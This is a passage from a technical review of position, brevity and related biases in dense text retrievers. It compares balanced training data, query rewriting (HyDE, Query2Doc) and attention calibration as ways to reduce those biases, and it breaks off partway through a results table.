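In all eight networks, retrieval was best near the position that the training set favoured. On SQuAD-PosQ, for answers in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B had an nDCG@10 of 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. For answers after character 500, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. The table gives the PSI on the same benchmark.

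| Network | Type | Pooling | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | CLS | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | Encoder | Mean | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | CLS | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | Encoder | CLS | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
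| GPT-2-medium | Decoder | Last token | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | Decoder | Last token | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | Decoder | Last token | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Decoder | Last token | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

This supports a causal claim, because only the position of the evidence changed between the runs of each network. Yu and colleagues describe their study as the first to manipulate this position directly. Hofstätter and colleagues had already manipulated it by rotating passages, but only to even out the positions. Shifting the preference towards the middle and the end is a stronger result, because it shows that a primacy bias is not inevitable in any of these networks.

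Balanced training did not reduce accuracy much on this benchmark. It gave the highest average nDCG@10 for five of the eight networks and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three. Repeating the data sampling with three random seeds for ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B gave the same pattern.

### How large the reduction is

Yu and colleagues report that balanced training cuts PSI by 56% to 87% across the position benchmarks, compared with whichever skewed training set gave the highest PSI. For several models, that was the set skewed toward the ends, which hardly resembles ordinary training data.

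The retrievers trained on beginnings are a more realistic baseline. Against this baseline, the cut on SQuAD-PosQ is nearly as large, at 52% to 86%. But on PosIR, Qwen3-0.6B's PSI falls only from 0.341 to 0.261, or by less than a quarter. Even this comparison probably overstates the benefit of balanced data, because the training set of beginnings contains no late evidence, while MS MARCO contains some.

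None of these percentages measures the difference between a balanced retriever and an off-the-shelf one, so a developer who rebalances an existing training set could see a much smaller improvement.

### Moving the same evidence

The position benchmarks use different questions for different positions. To remove this difference, Yu and colleagues tested the same held-out questions with the evidence in each position. They divided each article into thirds and placed the third containing the evidence at the beginning, middle or end, keeping the text of the other two thirds the same. They used 15,000 questions for ModernBERT-base and 3,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows the difference in average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, between the best and worst placements.

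| Training set | ModernBERT-base | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 37.7 | 20.8 |
| Middles | 24.8 | 17.3 |
| Ends | 32.2 | 25.8 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Moving the evidence made almost no difference to the balanced retrievers' scores. Nearly all the variation in those scores depended on which third of the original article the evidence came from. Questions about different parts of an article evidently differ in difficulty, so some of the PSI that balanced retrievers still have on the benchmarks may not be caused by position.

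Position explained most of the variation in the skewed retrievers, but in Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings, 28% came from which third of the document the text was originally in. That retriever had apparently also learned something about the content of opening paragraphs.

Yu and colleagues also cut PosIR's documents into five parts and reversed their order. The score of ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings then fell from 0.435 to 0.187 on questions whose evidence had moved from front to back, and rose from 0.272 to 0.382 on those whose evidence had moved forward. Training on ends gave the opposite pattern. But reversing a text changes more than the position of the evidence, so moving a single third is the cleaner test. With the balanced Qwen3-0.6B, both groups of questions scored higher after the reversal, which a position preference can't explain.

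A language model wrote all the training questions. If it phrases questions about openings in a recognisable way, a retriever might learn the phrasing instead of the position. To test this, Yu and colleagues ran the English-trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. The version trained on beginnings scored 0.639 for answers in the first 100 characters and 0.300 for answers after character 500. The version trained on ends scored 0.351 and 0.604. Because the preferences carried over to Korean, English phrasing is unlikely to explain them.

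### Effects on generated answers

To test whether the preference affects the answers users get, Yu and colleagues built a RAG system in which Qwen3-8B answered SQuAD questions from retrieved passages. They changed only the retriever, using the four versions of Qwen3-0.6B. F1 measures how well the words of the generated answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Retriever's training set | One passage, early answers | One passage, late answers | Five passages, early answers | Five passages, late answers |
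|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 52.3 | 28.9 | 64.9 | 43.2 |
| Ends | 33.0 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 64.4 |
| Balanced | 47.5 | 45.4 | 63.5 | 60.1 |

An answer counts as early if it starts within the first 100 characters of the passage and late if it starts after character 500. Supplying five passages instead of one raised the scores but did not remove the gap between early and late answers.

When the retriever missed the right passage, F1 fell to between 12.0 and 14.4, lower than the 16.9 to 19.3 that Qwen3-8B scored on the same questions without any passage. Fayyaz and colleagues had seen a similar drop with foils.

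### Benchmarks that reward an early preference

Yu and colleagues found that retrievers trained on beginnings scored highest on the three BEIR datasets they examined. Averaged over the eight networks and three datasets, nDCG@10 was 0.393 for training on beginnings, 0.345 for balanced training, 0.241 for training on middles and 0.220 for training on ends.

The advantage comes from the two datasets with mostly early evidence, FEVER and HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, training on beginnings averaged 0.338, compared with 0.284 for balanced training. The overall average therefore depends on which datasets are included.

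The effect also varies between networks. For BERT-base, training on beginnings averaged 0.334, compared with 0.229 for balanced training. For Qwen3-0.6B, the two averages were almost equal (0.564 and 0.561) because balanced training lost 0.080 on FEVER but gained 0.074 on SciFact. TinyLlama-NoPE did slightly better with balanced training.

The advantage may come partly from content as well as position. FEVER and HotpotQA both search Wikipedia, and the questions about beginnings train a retriever on the kind of fact that opens a Wikipedia article. The 28% that content contributed in Qwen3-0.6B also suggests that content plays a part. Expecting answers at the beginning is useful if a collection does put them there, but a high score on such a collection doesn't show how well the retriever will do on contracts or technical manuals, where the important clause may be on the last page.

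### Where the pooling token attends

A data explanation still has to work through some part of the network, and attention is the obvious candidate. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, arranged them in every possible order, and compared the document's embedding with each article's own. Every article appeared in every position, so differences in content cancel out. They tested mGTE, which uses the vector of a start token much like CLS, and jina-v3, which averages the token vectors. These are the cosines for documents made of three articles:

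| Model and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The first article dominates in every row, but its margin varies widely. In mGTE, its lead over the second is 0.05 in English and 0.51 in German. Both results come from the same network, so architecture alone can't determine the size of the bias. Differences in the amount of English and German training text might explain the gap, though Schuhmacher and colleagues did not test this.

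They then measured how mGTE's start token distributes its attention over successive blocks of 128 tokens. The first block received the most. This front-loading only partly matched the pattern of the embeddings, and the match alone is just a correlation. But when they evened out the start token's attention in the trained model, the first article's lead shrank, which is causal evidence that front-loaded attention contributes to the bias in mGTE. This doesn't show where the front-loading comes from, because a network learns its attention weights from data.

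jina-v3 averages all token vectors with equal weight, so it has no pooling token whose attention could favour the first article. Yet the first article's token vectors changed less than those of later articles, compared with encoding each article alone. The bias can therefore arise before the pooling step.

Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *LMK > CLS*, give an architectural reason for front-loading. Under RoPE, the position encoding that rotates vectors, the attention score between the CLS token at position 0 and a token at position $n$ is

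$$q_{\text{CLS}}^\top R_n\, k_n .$$

Here $q_{\text{CLS}}$ and $k_n$ are the vectors that attention compares, and $R_n$ rotates by angles that grow with $n$. Doshi and colleagues argue that the score weakens as $n$ grows, so CLS draws mostly on nearby tokens, which are the first ones in the text. This weakening is a tendency across many dimensions, because a rotation doesn't shorten a vector, and a distant token that matches well can still score highly.

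Their measurements fit the argument. On documents of more than 8,192 tokens, the CLS token in the last layer of mmBERT-base, a multilingual encoder, attended mostly to the beginning. Training on longer texts reduced this bias but did not remove it. They also trained a version that averages the vectors of marker tokens placed throughout the text. Its attention was not concentrated at the beginning, even though its training texts had at most 512 tokens. The pooling method can therefore affect how attention is distributed, which is evidence against an explanation based on data alone.

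Yu and colleagues found that the choice of pooling mattered less for rankings. They trained ModernBERT-base on their four sets with CLS, mean, last-token and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each dimension). Pooling changed how well the retriever did overall, but the favoured position followed the training set with every pooling method. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues trained and tested on documents of broadly similar lengths, while Doshi and colleagues saw the strongest concentration on documents much longer than the training texts, a range the training data did not cover.

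### Attention that runs from left to right

Decoders have a further asymmetry, the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. ("Causal" refers here to the order of the tokens, not to cause and effect.) Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this mask alone favours the beginning. If $A^{(t)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $t$, the share of input token $j$ in the final vector of token $i$ is

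$$\left(A^{(t)} A^{(t-1)} \cdots A^{(0)}\right)_{ij} .$$

Under their assumptions, the share of the first token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about.

A three-token text shows why. Suppose each token attends equally to every token it can reach. After one layer, the last token's vector draws equally on all three tokens. In the second layer, it draws on the first token again, both directly and through the second token, half of whose vector already comes from the first. The left half of the table shows the last token's vector across three layers.

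| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token | First, with residual | Second, with residual | Third, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The right half adds a feature of real transformers that the theorem leaves out. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps part of its own vector. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, model this by replacing $A^{(t)}$ with

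$$R^{(t)} = (1 - \lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention in layer $t$. The table uses $\lambda_t = 0.5$. After three layers the first and last tokens both count for more than the middle one. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token takes over completely only if the $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity over endless layers. In 30 combinations of language model and dataset, their version came much closer to the measured influence of each token than the attention-only theory did, with an average distance of 0.09 instead of 0.62.

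Position encodings also pull towards recent tokens. ALiBi subtracts $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that after $t$ layers the most influential token then stands about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. With $m = 0.1$, that is 114 tokens back for 12 layers and 228 for 24, so depth moves the peak towards the beginning and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

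Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks, which had to find the matching item among eight and report its label. During training, the match was equally likely to appear in any position. The trained networks still tended to do better when it came early, and adding layers strengthened this bias. The architecture therefore produced a bias even though the data was balanced. This is causal evidence for the second explanation, though the network and task were much simpler than in document retrieval.

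The theory does not predict the bias of actual retrievers well. Encoders have no causal mask, yet retrievers built from them usually favour the beginning. Decoders don't necessarily start with the predicted preference either. Yu and colleagues removed one third of a document at a time and measured how much its embedding changed. Before any retrieval training, Qwen3-0.6B favoured the end. Removing the last third changed the embedding by 0.102, and removing the first third changed it by only 0.014. Training on beginnings reversed this preference, with changes of 0.029 for the last third and 0.257 for the first.

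### Gradients in two finished models

Zeng and colleagues looked inside two of the models they had tested on PosIR, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which favours the beginning, and NV-Embed-v2, which favours the end. For each token's input vector $w_i$ they computed

$$\left\| \nabla_{w_i}\, s(q, d) \right\| ,$$

the size of the gradient of the score, which measures how much a small change to that token would change the score. They used 3,131 English pairs of query and document, with the evidence always near the middle, so a peak at either end can't come from the evidence itself.

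In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the gradient was by far the largest at the very beginning of the document, fell sharply, and rose again at the last token. Zeng and colleagues suspect that last-token pooling causes this final rise. In NV-Embed-v2, the gradient was low over the first fifth of the document and rose from the midpoint to the end. Each pattern is consistent with that model's rankings.

Zeng and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not alter any tokens to see whether the rankings changed, and because the two models differ in training, pooling and attention, we can't tell which difference matters. A token with a large gradient doesn't necessarily raise the score, since changing it could move the score either way. But NV-Embed-v2's tokens attend in both directions, so a causal mask in the finished model can't be the reason for its unusual preference.

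### What balanced training leaves behind

A retriever can learn a position preference from its training data only if its network can detect position. Yu and colleagues showed this by setting BERT's position vectors to zero and repeating the training. The retriever trained on beginnings no longer did better on early answers, and the one trained on ends no longer did better on late ones. Both still retrieved reasonably well, with an average nDCG@10 between 0.39 and 0.47. TinyLlama-NoPE has no position vectors but still learned the preferences, presumably because its causal mask and last-token pooling provide information about token order.

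Wu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small networks. When the training data favoured the first and last positions, networks with a position encoding learned both preferences, while those with only a causal mask learned just the preference for the first. So the architecture can limit which preferences a network learns from its data.

Some position tendencies also remain in the embeddings after training. When Yu and colleagues moved the evidence within a document, cosine similarity peaked at the position favored in training in five of the eight networks. In GPT-2-medium, the peak stayed at the last position after all three kinds of skewed training, even though its rankings on SQuAD-PosQ did follow the training data. BERT-base peaked near the middle when trained on evidence at the end, and TinyLlama-NoPE peaked at the beginning when trained on evidence in the middle. Balanced training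 made the similarity curves much flatter in most networks, but not perfectly flat.

Models that match images with captions keep more of their position bias after training on shuffled text. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, trained one such model, Long-CLIP, on captions with their sentences in random order. They then masked all but the opening segment of a caption and moved that segment to the end. The share of searches that ranked the right image first fell from 0.581 to 0.382, compared with a fall from 0.581 to 0.278 when the model was trained on ordinary captions. Shuffling removed about a third of the drop. The rest does not necessarily come from the architecture, because Long-CLIP starts from a model already trained on captions in their normal order.

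Yu and colleagues' networks had no earlier retrieval training to undo, which may be one reason balanced data worked so well on them. They were also fairly small, with at most 1.1 billion parameters, and were trained without hard negatives. Commercial embedding models are trained in several stages on much larger mixtures of data, and none of these studies measured where answers appear in the training texts for Qwen3-Embedding or NV-Embed-v2. The experiments show that training data can set the direction of the bias, but whether it did so in those two models is still a guess.

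## Rewriting the query

Balanced training data can nearly remove a position preference, but a developer must then retrain the retriever and re-encode every document. Changing the query takes much less work, and many RAG systems already have a language model reword each question before the search. In a study that appeared at ACL in July 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested whether such changes also reduce the four biases that ColDeR measures.

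In a single-vector retriever that uses the dot product, the preference for one document over another is

$$\delta = q^\top d_1 - q^\top d_2 = q^\top (d_1 - d_2) .$$

Rewriting the query changes $q$ but not $d_1 - d_2$. It can shrink or reverse the retriever's preference for one document over the other, but it can't restore evidence that was lost when a document was encoded as a vector.

### Five ways to change a query

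Plain rewriting asks a language model to rephrase the question. For example, "Where was Cesare Mori born?" becomes "What is the birthplace of Cesare Mori?" The rewritten queries averaged 8.3 words, up from 7.3, and kept 57% of the original terms.

HyDE searches with an invented answer. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, had a language model write passages that might answer the question, then used the average embedding of those passages as the query. The passages may contain false details. The hope is that they still resemble a real answer more than a question does, and that the embedding loses most of the false details. One version includes the question in the average. With $N$ invented passages $\hat d_k$ and an encoder $f$, the search vector is

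$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[f(q) + \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat d_k)\right] .$$

Goyal and colleagues searched with one passage written by a language model and left the question out, so nothing keeps the search close to the original wording. For the question about Cesare Mori, the model wrote a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia.

In *Query2doc*, Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) kept the question, put it in front of a passage invented by a language model, and encoded the two as one text. They gave the model four examples and trained their retrievers on the expanded queries, while Goyal and colleagues gave no examples and used existing retrievers.

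Both methods were already known to help strong retrievers less. On a web-search test, HyDE raised the nDCG@10 of Contriever from 44.5 to 61.3 when Contriever had not been trained on judged queries. Contriever trained on MS MARCO scored 62.1 without HyDE and between 60.2 and 67.4 with it, depending on the language model. Gao, Ma and colleagues describe using HyDE with a trained retriever as "not the intended usage", but it is the relevant case here because the retrievers in the bias tests have had such training.

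The last two methods are HyDE and Query2Doc with a language model that, before writing passages, is trained for ten rounds on the Wikipedia article from which the document pair was made. Goyal and colleagues present this as domain adaptation and recommend it for high-stakes uses. But in an ordinary search, nobody knows which document holds the answer. A system that did know could give that document to the language model and skip the search. The method would also need a separate training run for each source document. Training once on the whole collection would be realistic, but the study doesn't test that.

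### Smaller t, same foils

Gemma 3 12B generated the invented passages and rewrites in these results; a smaller Qwen3 model gave similar patterns. As before, the average size of $t$ is taken over six retrievers and four cues. The foil columns give the share of 250 pairs in which the document with the evidence scored higher.

| Query | Average size of t | Significant biases out of 24 | Foils, RetroMAE | Foils, Contriever-MSMARCO | Foils, COCO-DR |
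|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.72 | 21 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Plain rewriting | 4.02 | 13 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| HyDE, trained on the source | 6.78 | 19 | 2.8% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| Query2Doc, trained on the source | 6.07 | 17 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 19.2% |

Brevity remained the strongest bias under every method. Plain rewriting lowered its average $t$ from 15.57 to 6.62, and HyDE lowered it to 11.10. Plain rewriting also cut repetition from 5.17 to 2.37, while HyDE and Query2Doc left it close to 5, perhaps because invented passages tend to repeat the entity's name themselves. For position, Query2Doc did best, with a fall from 5.28 to 2.81, and HyDE made a slight increase to 5.39. (Goyal and colleagues also write that plain rewriting beat the other methods on all four biases, which their position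 figures contradict.)

On the foils, the order is nearly reversed. Plain rewriting didn't help two of the retrievers, and it gained COCO-DR four pairs out of 250. HyDE raised COCO-DR from 5 correct pairs to 50, and the trained variant raised it to 65, a thirteenfold improvement, as Goyal and colleagues point out. But the foil still wins 74% of the time, which is worse than chance. The other two retrievers never exceeded 5.2% accuracy.

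With HyDE, COCO-DR improved more on foils than the other retrievers did, but its average $t$ nearly doubled, from 4.09 to 7.66, so by that measure it became much more biased. This is possibly because the average ignores the sign of $t$. A paragraph-length query might lead COCO-DR to prefer longer documents, which would help against short foils, but a $t$ of −8 for brevity would count as much as +8 in the average. Goyal and colleagues report only the sizes of $t$, so this explanation is a guess.

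### Help from knowing the answer

HyDE could also help a retriever rank evidence above foils without making it any less biased. If the invented passage for the *Assassin's Creed Unity* question names Ubisoft, it shares that word with the evidence document but not with the foil. The retrievers that Avigad and colleagues tested already favoured passages containing the expected answer, and HyDE adds an expected answer to the query.

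Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, measured how much such knowledge matters in fact-checking. They sorted claims by whether the invented passage contained a sentence that followed from the annotated evidence. On FEVER, 83.5% of the passages from GPT-4o-mini did. Without HyDE, Contriever found 26.8% of the evidence in its top five results. With HyDE, it found 40.0% for the claims whose passages contained such a sentence and 23.4% for the rest. The 26.8% covers all claims, and those without such a sentence may be harder to search for, so the drop to 23.4% doesn't prove that HyDE hurt them. Still, the gain went to claims whose evidence the language model could largely reproduce.

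ColDeR's facts come from Wikipedia, which language models have learned well. Splitting the foil test results the same way would be informative. If HyDE succeeded mostly on pairs where its generated passage named the right answer, it would offer little protection on a company's private documents.

### How noise lowers t

Goyal and colleagues explain the contrast between the two tests by noise. Suppose the favoured document leads by 0.040 on average over 200 pairs, and the lead has a standard deviation of 0.065. Then

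$$t = \frac{0.040}{0.065/\sqrt{200}} \approx 8.7 .$$

Now suppose rewriting leaves the average lead at 0.040 but raises its standard deviation across pairs to 0.140. The same formula gives about 4.0. The formula's two results are close to the study's averages before and after plain rewriting, even though the mean preference in this example hasn't changed.

If the leads are normally distributed, the favoured document now wins 61% of the pairs instead of 73%. This changes the rankings but doesn't improve them, because the extra losses are random. A retriever that assigned scores at random would also have a $t$ near zero.

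The rewrites themselves suggest where some of the variation comes from. They left the entity's name intact in only 72.5% of cases. In the test of literal names this matters a great deal, because the original query determines which document counts as the match. If a rewrite turns "NYC" into "New York City", the supposed mismatch becomes the match and the lead changes sign. In the extreme case where every altered name took the other document's form, an average lead of 0.040 would shrink to

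$$0.725 \times 0.040 - 0.275 \times 0.040 = 0.018,$$

even though the retriever preferred matching names as strongly as ever. The true effect is probably smaller, since some alterations will match neither document.

The noise account is plausible. Separate figures for the average lead and its standard deviation would settle the matter, but the study doesn't report them. The foil results are some evidence against it. For Contriever-MSMARCO, the original foil result had a $t$ of about −42 over 250 pairs, so the foil led by 2.7 standard deviations on average. Doubling the standard deviation should have let the evidence document win about 9% of the pairs by chance, but it won 0.8%, the same as before rewriting. Perhaps foil scores already vary so much that rewriting adds comparatively little variation.

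### Correlation with the cue

Goyal and colleagues also checked whether the scores still followed the cue by repeating their rank correlations between score and cue for each kind of query. In the table, a minus sign means the correlation became weaker.

| Query | Brevity | Literal names | Position | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, size of correlation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Plain rewriting | −10% | +7% | +373% | +112% |
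| HyDE | −56% | −20% | +2% | +59% |
| HyDE, trained on the source | −49% | −19% | −54% | +9% |
| Query2Doc | −48% | −36% | +55% | +13% |
| Query2Doc, trained on the source | −53% | −32% | −23% | +21% |

Both measures of brevity bias improved under all five methods. For repetition bias under plain rewriting, $t$ fell by 54% but the correlation more than doubled. The two measures also moved in opposite directions for position bias under Query2Doc, where $t$ fell by 47% and the correlation rose by 55%.

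Goyal and colleagues conclude that plain rewriting adds noise that hides the biases, whereas the invented passages, especially those from the trained models, make the scores depend less on the cues. Their conclusion about the invented passages fits the results for brevity and literal names well. Their explanation for plain rewriting is incomplete. Random noise in the scores would weaken a rank correlation as well as $t$, so something else must have raised the correlations.

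For literal names and repetition, part of the difference may come from a change in what is being measured. Both cues depend on the query's words, and the study recomputes them from each new query. "What is the publication date of *The Private Life of Helen of Troy*?" adds "is", "publication" and "date" to the original question and drops "when", "was" and "published". A document that contains "published" therefore overlaps less with the new query, whatever the retriever does. HyDE changes the measure far more, since it compares an entire invented paragraph with the document.

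The position cue depends only on the document, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But the 373% increase is hard to interpret because the baseline is so small. Applied to the average correlation of 0.11, it would give 0.52, higher than the original figure for any cue. If it is instead an average of six separate percentages, one retriever could account for most of it. For example, if five retrievers went from 0.13 to 0.20 and a sixth went from 0.01 to 0.20, the average correlation would rise only from 0.11 to 0.20, but the percentage increases would average about 360%. The 54% fall with trained HyDE also starts from a small baseline and might be a drop of only 0.06.

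These correlations also mix different queries, which ColDeR's pairs avoid. So neither measure is clearly better, and a claim of reduced bias is most convincing where the two agree, as they do for brevity.

### Can the biases be divided in two?

Goyal and colleagues divide the biases into two kinds based on these results. Comparison biases, such as literal matching, arise when the retriever compares the query with the document, and rewriting the query can reduce them. Encoding biases, especially position bias, are built into the document's vector and persist however the user phrases the question.

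Their own data do not fit this division well. Query2Doc, which changes only the query, cut the $t$ for position by 47% and the $t$ for repetition by about 3%. HyDE had no such effect on position, although in the printed examples both methods use the same invented passage and differ only in whether the question comes before it. So the way the query is built affects even the position bias. The brevity bias fits poorly too. They suggest that it may be deeply encoded in the document vectors because it remains the largest bias, but it is also the only one that every method reduced on both measures. Plain rewriting also slightly raised the correlation for literal names, the supposed comparison bias.

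The formula for $\delta$ shows why the encoding's effect is unlikely to be cleanly separable from the query's. Suppose moving the answer to the top changes a document's vector by $(0.05, -0.03)$. For the query $(1, 0)$, the version with the answer at the top scores 0.05 higher. For the query $(0.6, 0.8)$, it scores only $0.030 - 0.024 = 0.006$ higher, so the bias almost disappears even though the encoding is identical. The bias could be attributed to the encoding alone only if it were equally strong for every query.

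The distinction is partly right, though. Whoever rewrites the query can't see $d_1 - d_2$, which differs from one document to the next, so a rewrite that happens to cancel the preference for one pair may strengthen it for another. Removing the preference reliably requires changing the retriever. For position bias, the controlled training runs are much better evidence of this than the query experiments.

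### The cost in ordinary search

ColDeR's tests don't show whether the new queries find more relevant documents. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, a study of two dense retrievers, found that plain rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on financial questions, raised it by 5.1% on TREC-COVID and made no difference on SciFact. The losses coincided with reduced word overlap, as one would expect if the retrievers still favor exact wording and rewriting removes some of it.

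Invented passages can do damage as well. Sun and Surdeanu (2026), in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, tested them with BGE-large on 14 BEIR datasets. The original questions had an average nDCG@10 of 0.539, compared with 0.489 for HyDE and 0.511 for Query2Doc. They then encoded the question and the passage separately and combined the two vectors, $q$ and $z$:

$$\hat q = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha z}{\|(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha z\|} .$$

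With $\alpha = 0.15$, the same passages gave 0.549 and 0.547, slightly better than the questions alone. So the passages contained useful information, and the loss came from weighting them more heavily than the question.

Sun and Surdeanu did not measure the four biases, but the formula implies that the setting that protects ordinary search also keeps most of the original bias. Before the division, which doesn't affect the ranking, the gap between two documents' scores for the combined query is 85% of their gap for the question plus 15% of their gap for the passage. If a short document leads by 0.10 for the question and the two documents tie for the passage, the short one still leads by 0.085. To reverse the order, the other document's lead for the passage would have to be more than 5.7 times the short document's lead for the question.

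A system could also use the original and expanded queries at different stages. In *AstroGenesis (2026)*, a research assistant for astrophysics, HyDE raised the share of relevant papers among the candidates from 0.920 to 0.943 for questions that need several papers, but worsened the ranking when the target was a single paper. Its developers plan to gather candidates with the expanded query and rank them with the original one. If the same retriever does that ranking, a short document that repeats the question's words will keep its advantage.

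## Changing document encoding and ranking

A developer can keep the trained retriever and change how it encodes each document, how many vectors the index stores per document, or how the system ranks the results. Balanced training data helps only if the developer retrains the retriever, and rewriting the query leaves the document vectors unchanged.

### Evening out the pooling token's attention

In several retrievers, the pooling token attends mostly to the start of the text. Schuhmacher and colleagues counter this with attention calibration, which adjusts a trained model while it encodes a document:

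1. In one layer, take the attention weights that the pooling token gives to every token, including itself. They add up to 1.
2. Put the pooling token in a basket of its own, and divide the other tokens, in order, into baskets of a fixed size, such as 128 tokens.
3. Rescale the weights so that every basket has the same total, while tokens in the same basket keep their relative weights.
4. Compute the rest of the layer with the new weights. Do the same in each attention head of each chosen layer.

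Let $a_k$ be the weight of token $k$, $S_k$ the total weight of its basket, and $n$ the number of baskets, including the pooling token's own. The new weight is

$$a'_k = \frac{a_k}{n\,S_k} .$$

Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2027), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, a paper for the WSDM conference in February 2027, make two changes. The first is a strength setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the new weights with the old ones:

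$$\hat a_k = \lambda\, a'_k + (1-\lambda)\, a_k .$$

The second change protects the weight that the pooling token gives to itself, $a_s$. In gte-multilingual-base (the model that Schuhmacher and colleagues call mGTE), $a_s$ is between 0.83 and 0.89 in layers 5 to 8. In bge-m3, it is below 0.09 throughout the second half of the network. With six baskets, the original formula sets it to 0.17 in both. Where $a_s$ was 0.85, this multiplies the total weight of the text by more than five, which has nothing to do with position. Michail and colleagues therefore leave $a_s$ alone and divide only the remainder among the $n-1$ baskets of text:

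$$a'_k = \frac{(1-a_s)\,a_k}{(n-1)\,S_k} .$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, with A and B in the first basket and C and D in the second.

| Weights | Pooling token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Original formula | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Self-attention kept, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Self-attention kept, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

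Before calibration, the first basket has four times the weight of the second. Half-strength calibration reduces this ratio to about 1.9, and full calibration makes the two weights equal. A always has twice the weight of B.

Equal attention does not guarantee equal influence on the embedding. Calibration changes only the pooling token's attention weights, so the other tokens' vectors may still favour the start of the text. It also does not apply to retrievers that average their token vectors. Position bias may also mask a language preference. When Schuhmacher and colleagues applied calibration to documents with one German article followed by several English ones, the English articles became better represented than the German one, because the German article no longer benefited from coming first.

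### Half strength and full strength

Schuhmacher and colleagues measured how well an embedding represents each part of a document, but did not test search. Michail and colleagues tested search, starting with FineWeb-PosQ. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for answers in each third of a text, with calibration applied in the last half of the layers using baskets of 128 tokens.

| Model | Calibration | Beginning | Middle | End | Average | PSI |
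|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | None | 87.2 | 78.0 | 72.2 | 79.1 | 0.171 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Half, self-attention kept | 85.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 0.124 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Full, self-attention kept | 82.9 | 81.9 | 76.9 | 80.5 | 0.072 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Full, original formula | 79.4 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 77.7 | 0.068 |
| bge-m3 | None | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 0.190 |
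| bge-m3 | Half, self-attention kept | 86.6 | 80.6 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 0.129 |
| bge-m3 | Full, self-attention kept | 77.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 0.037 |
| bge-m3 | Full, original formula | 75.4 | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 0.053 |

Under the original formula, bge-m3 loses 13.4 points on early answers and gains only 4.8 on late ones. It then scores worst on early answers, yet its PSI looks excellent. At half strength, it loses 2.2 points on early answers and gains 3.6 on late ones. As a control, Michail and colleagues fixed $a_s$ at 0.3 in both models. At full strength, this hurt bge-m3 even more, lowering its score on early answers to 65.3, so moving $a_s$ far from its usual value seems to be part of the problem.

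They then fixed the settings at half strength, before running anything on PosIR, and applied them to its ten languages. The table shows the version that keeps $a_s$, along with a simpler method that encodes a document's chunks separately and averages their vectors.

| Model | Encoding | PSI, up to 512 tokens | PSI, 513–1,024 | PSI, 1,025–1,536 | PSI, 1,537–2,048 | nDCG@10, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
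| gte-multilingual-base | Unchanged | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 47.4 |
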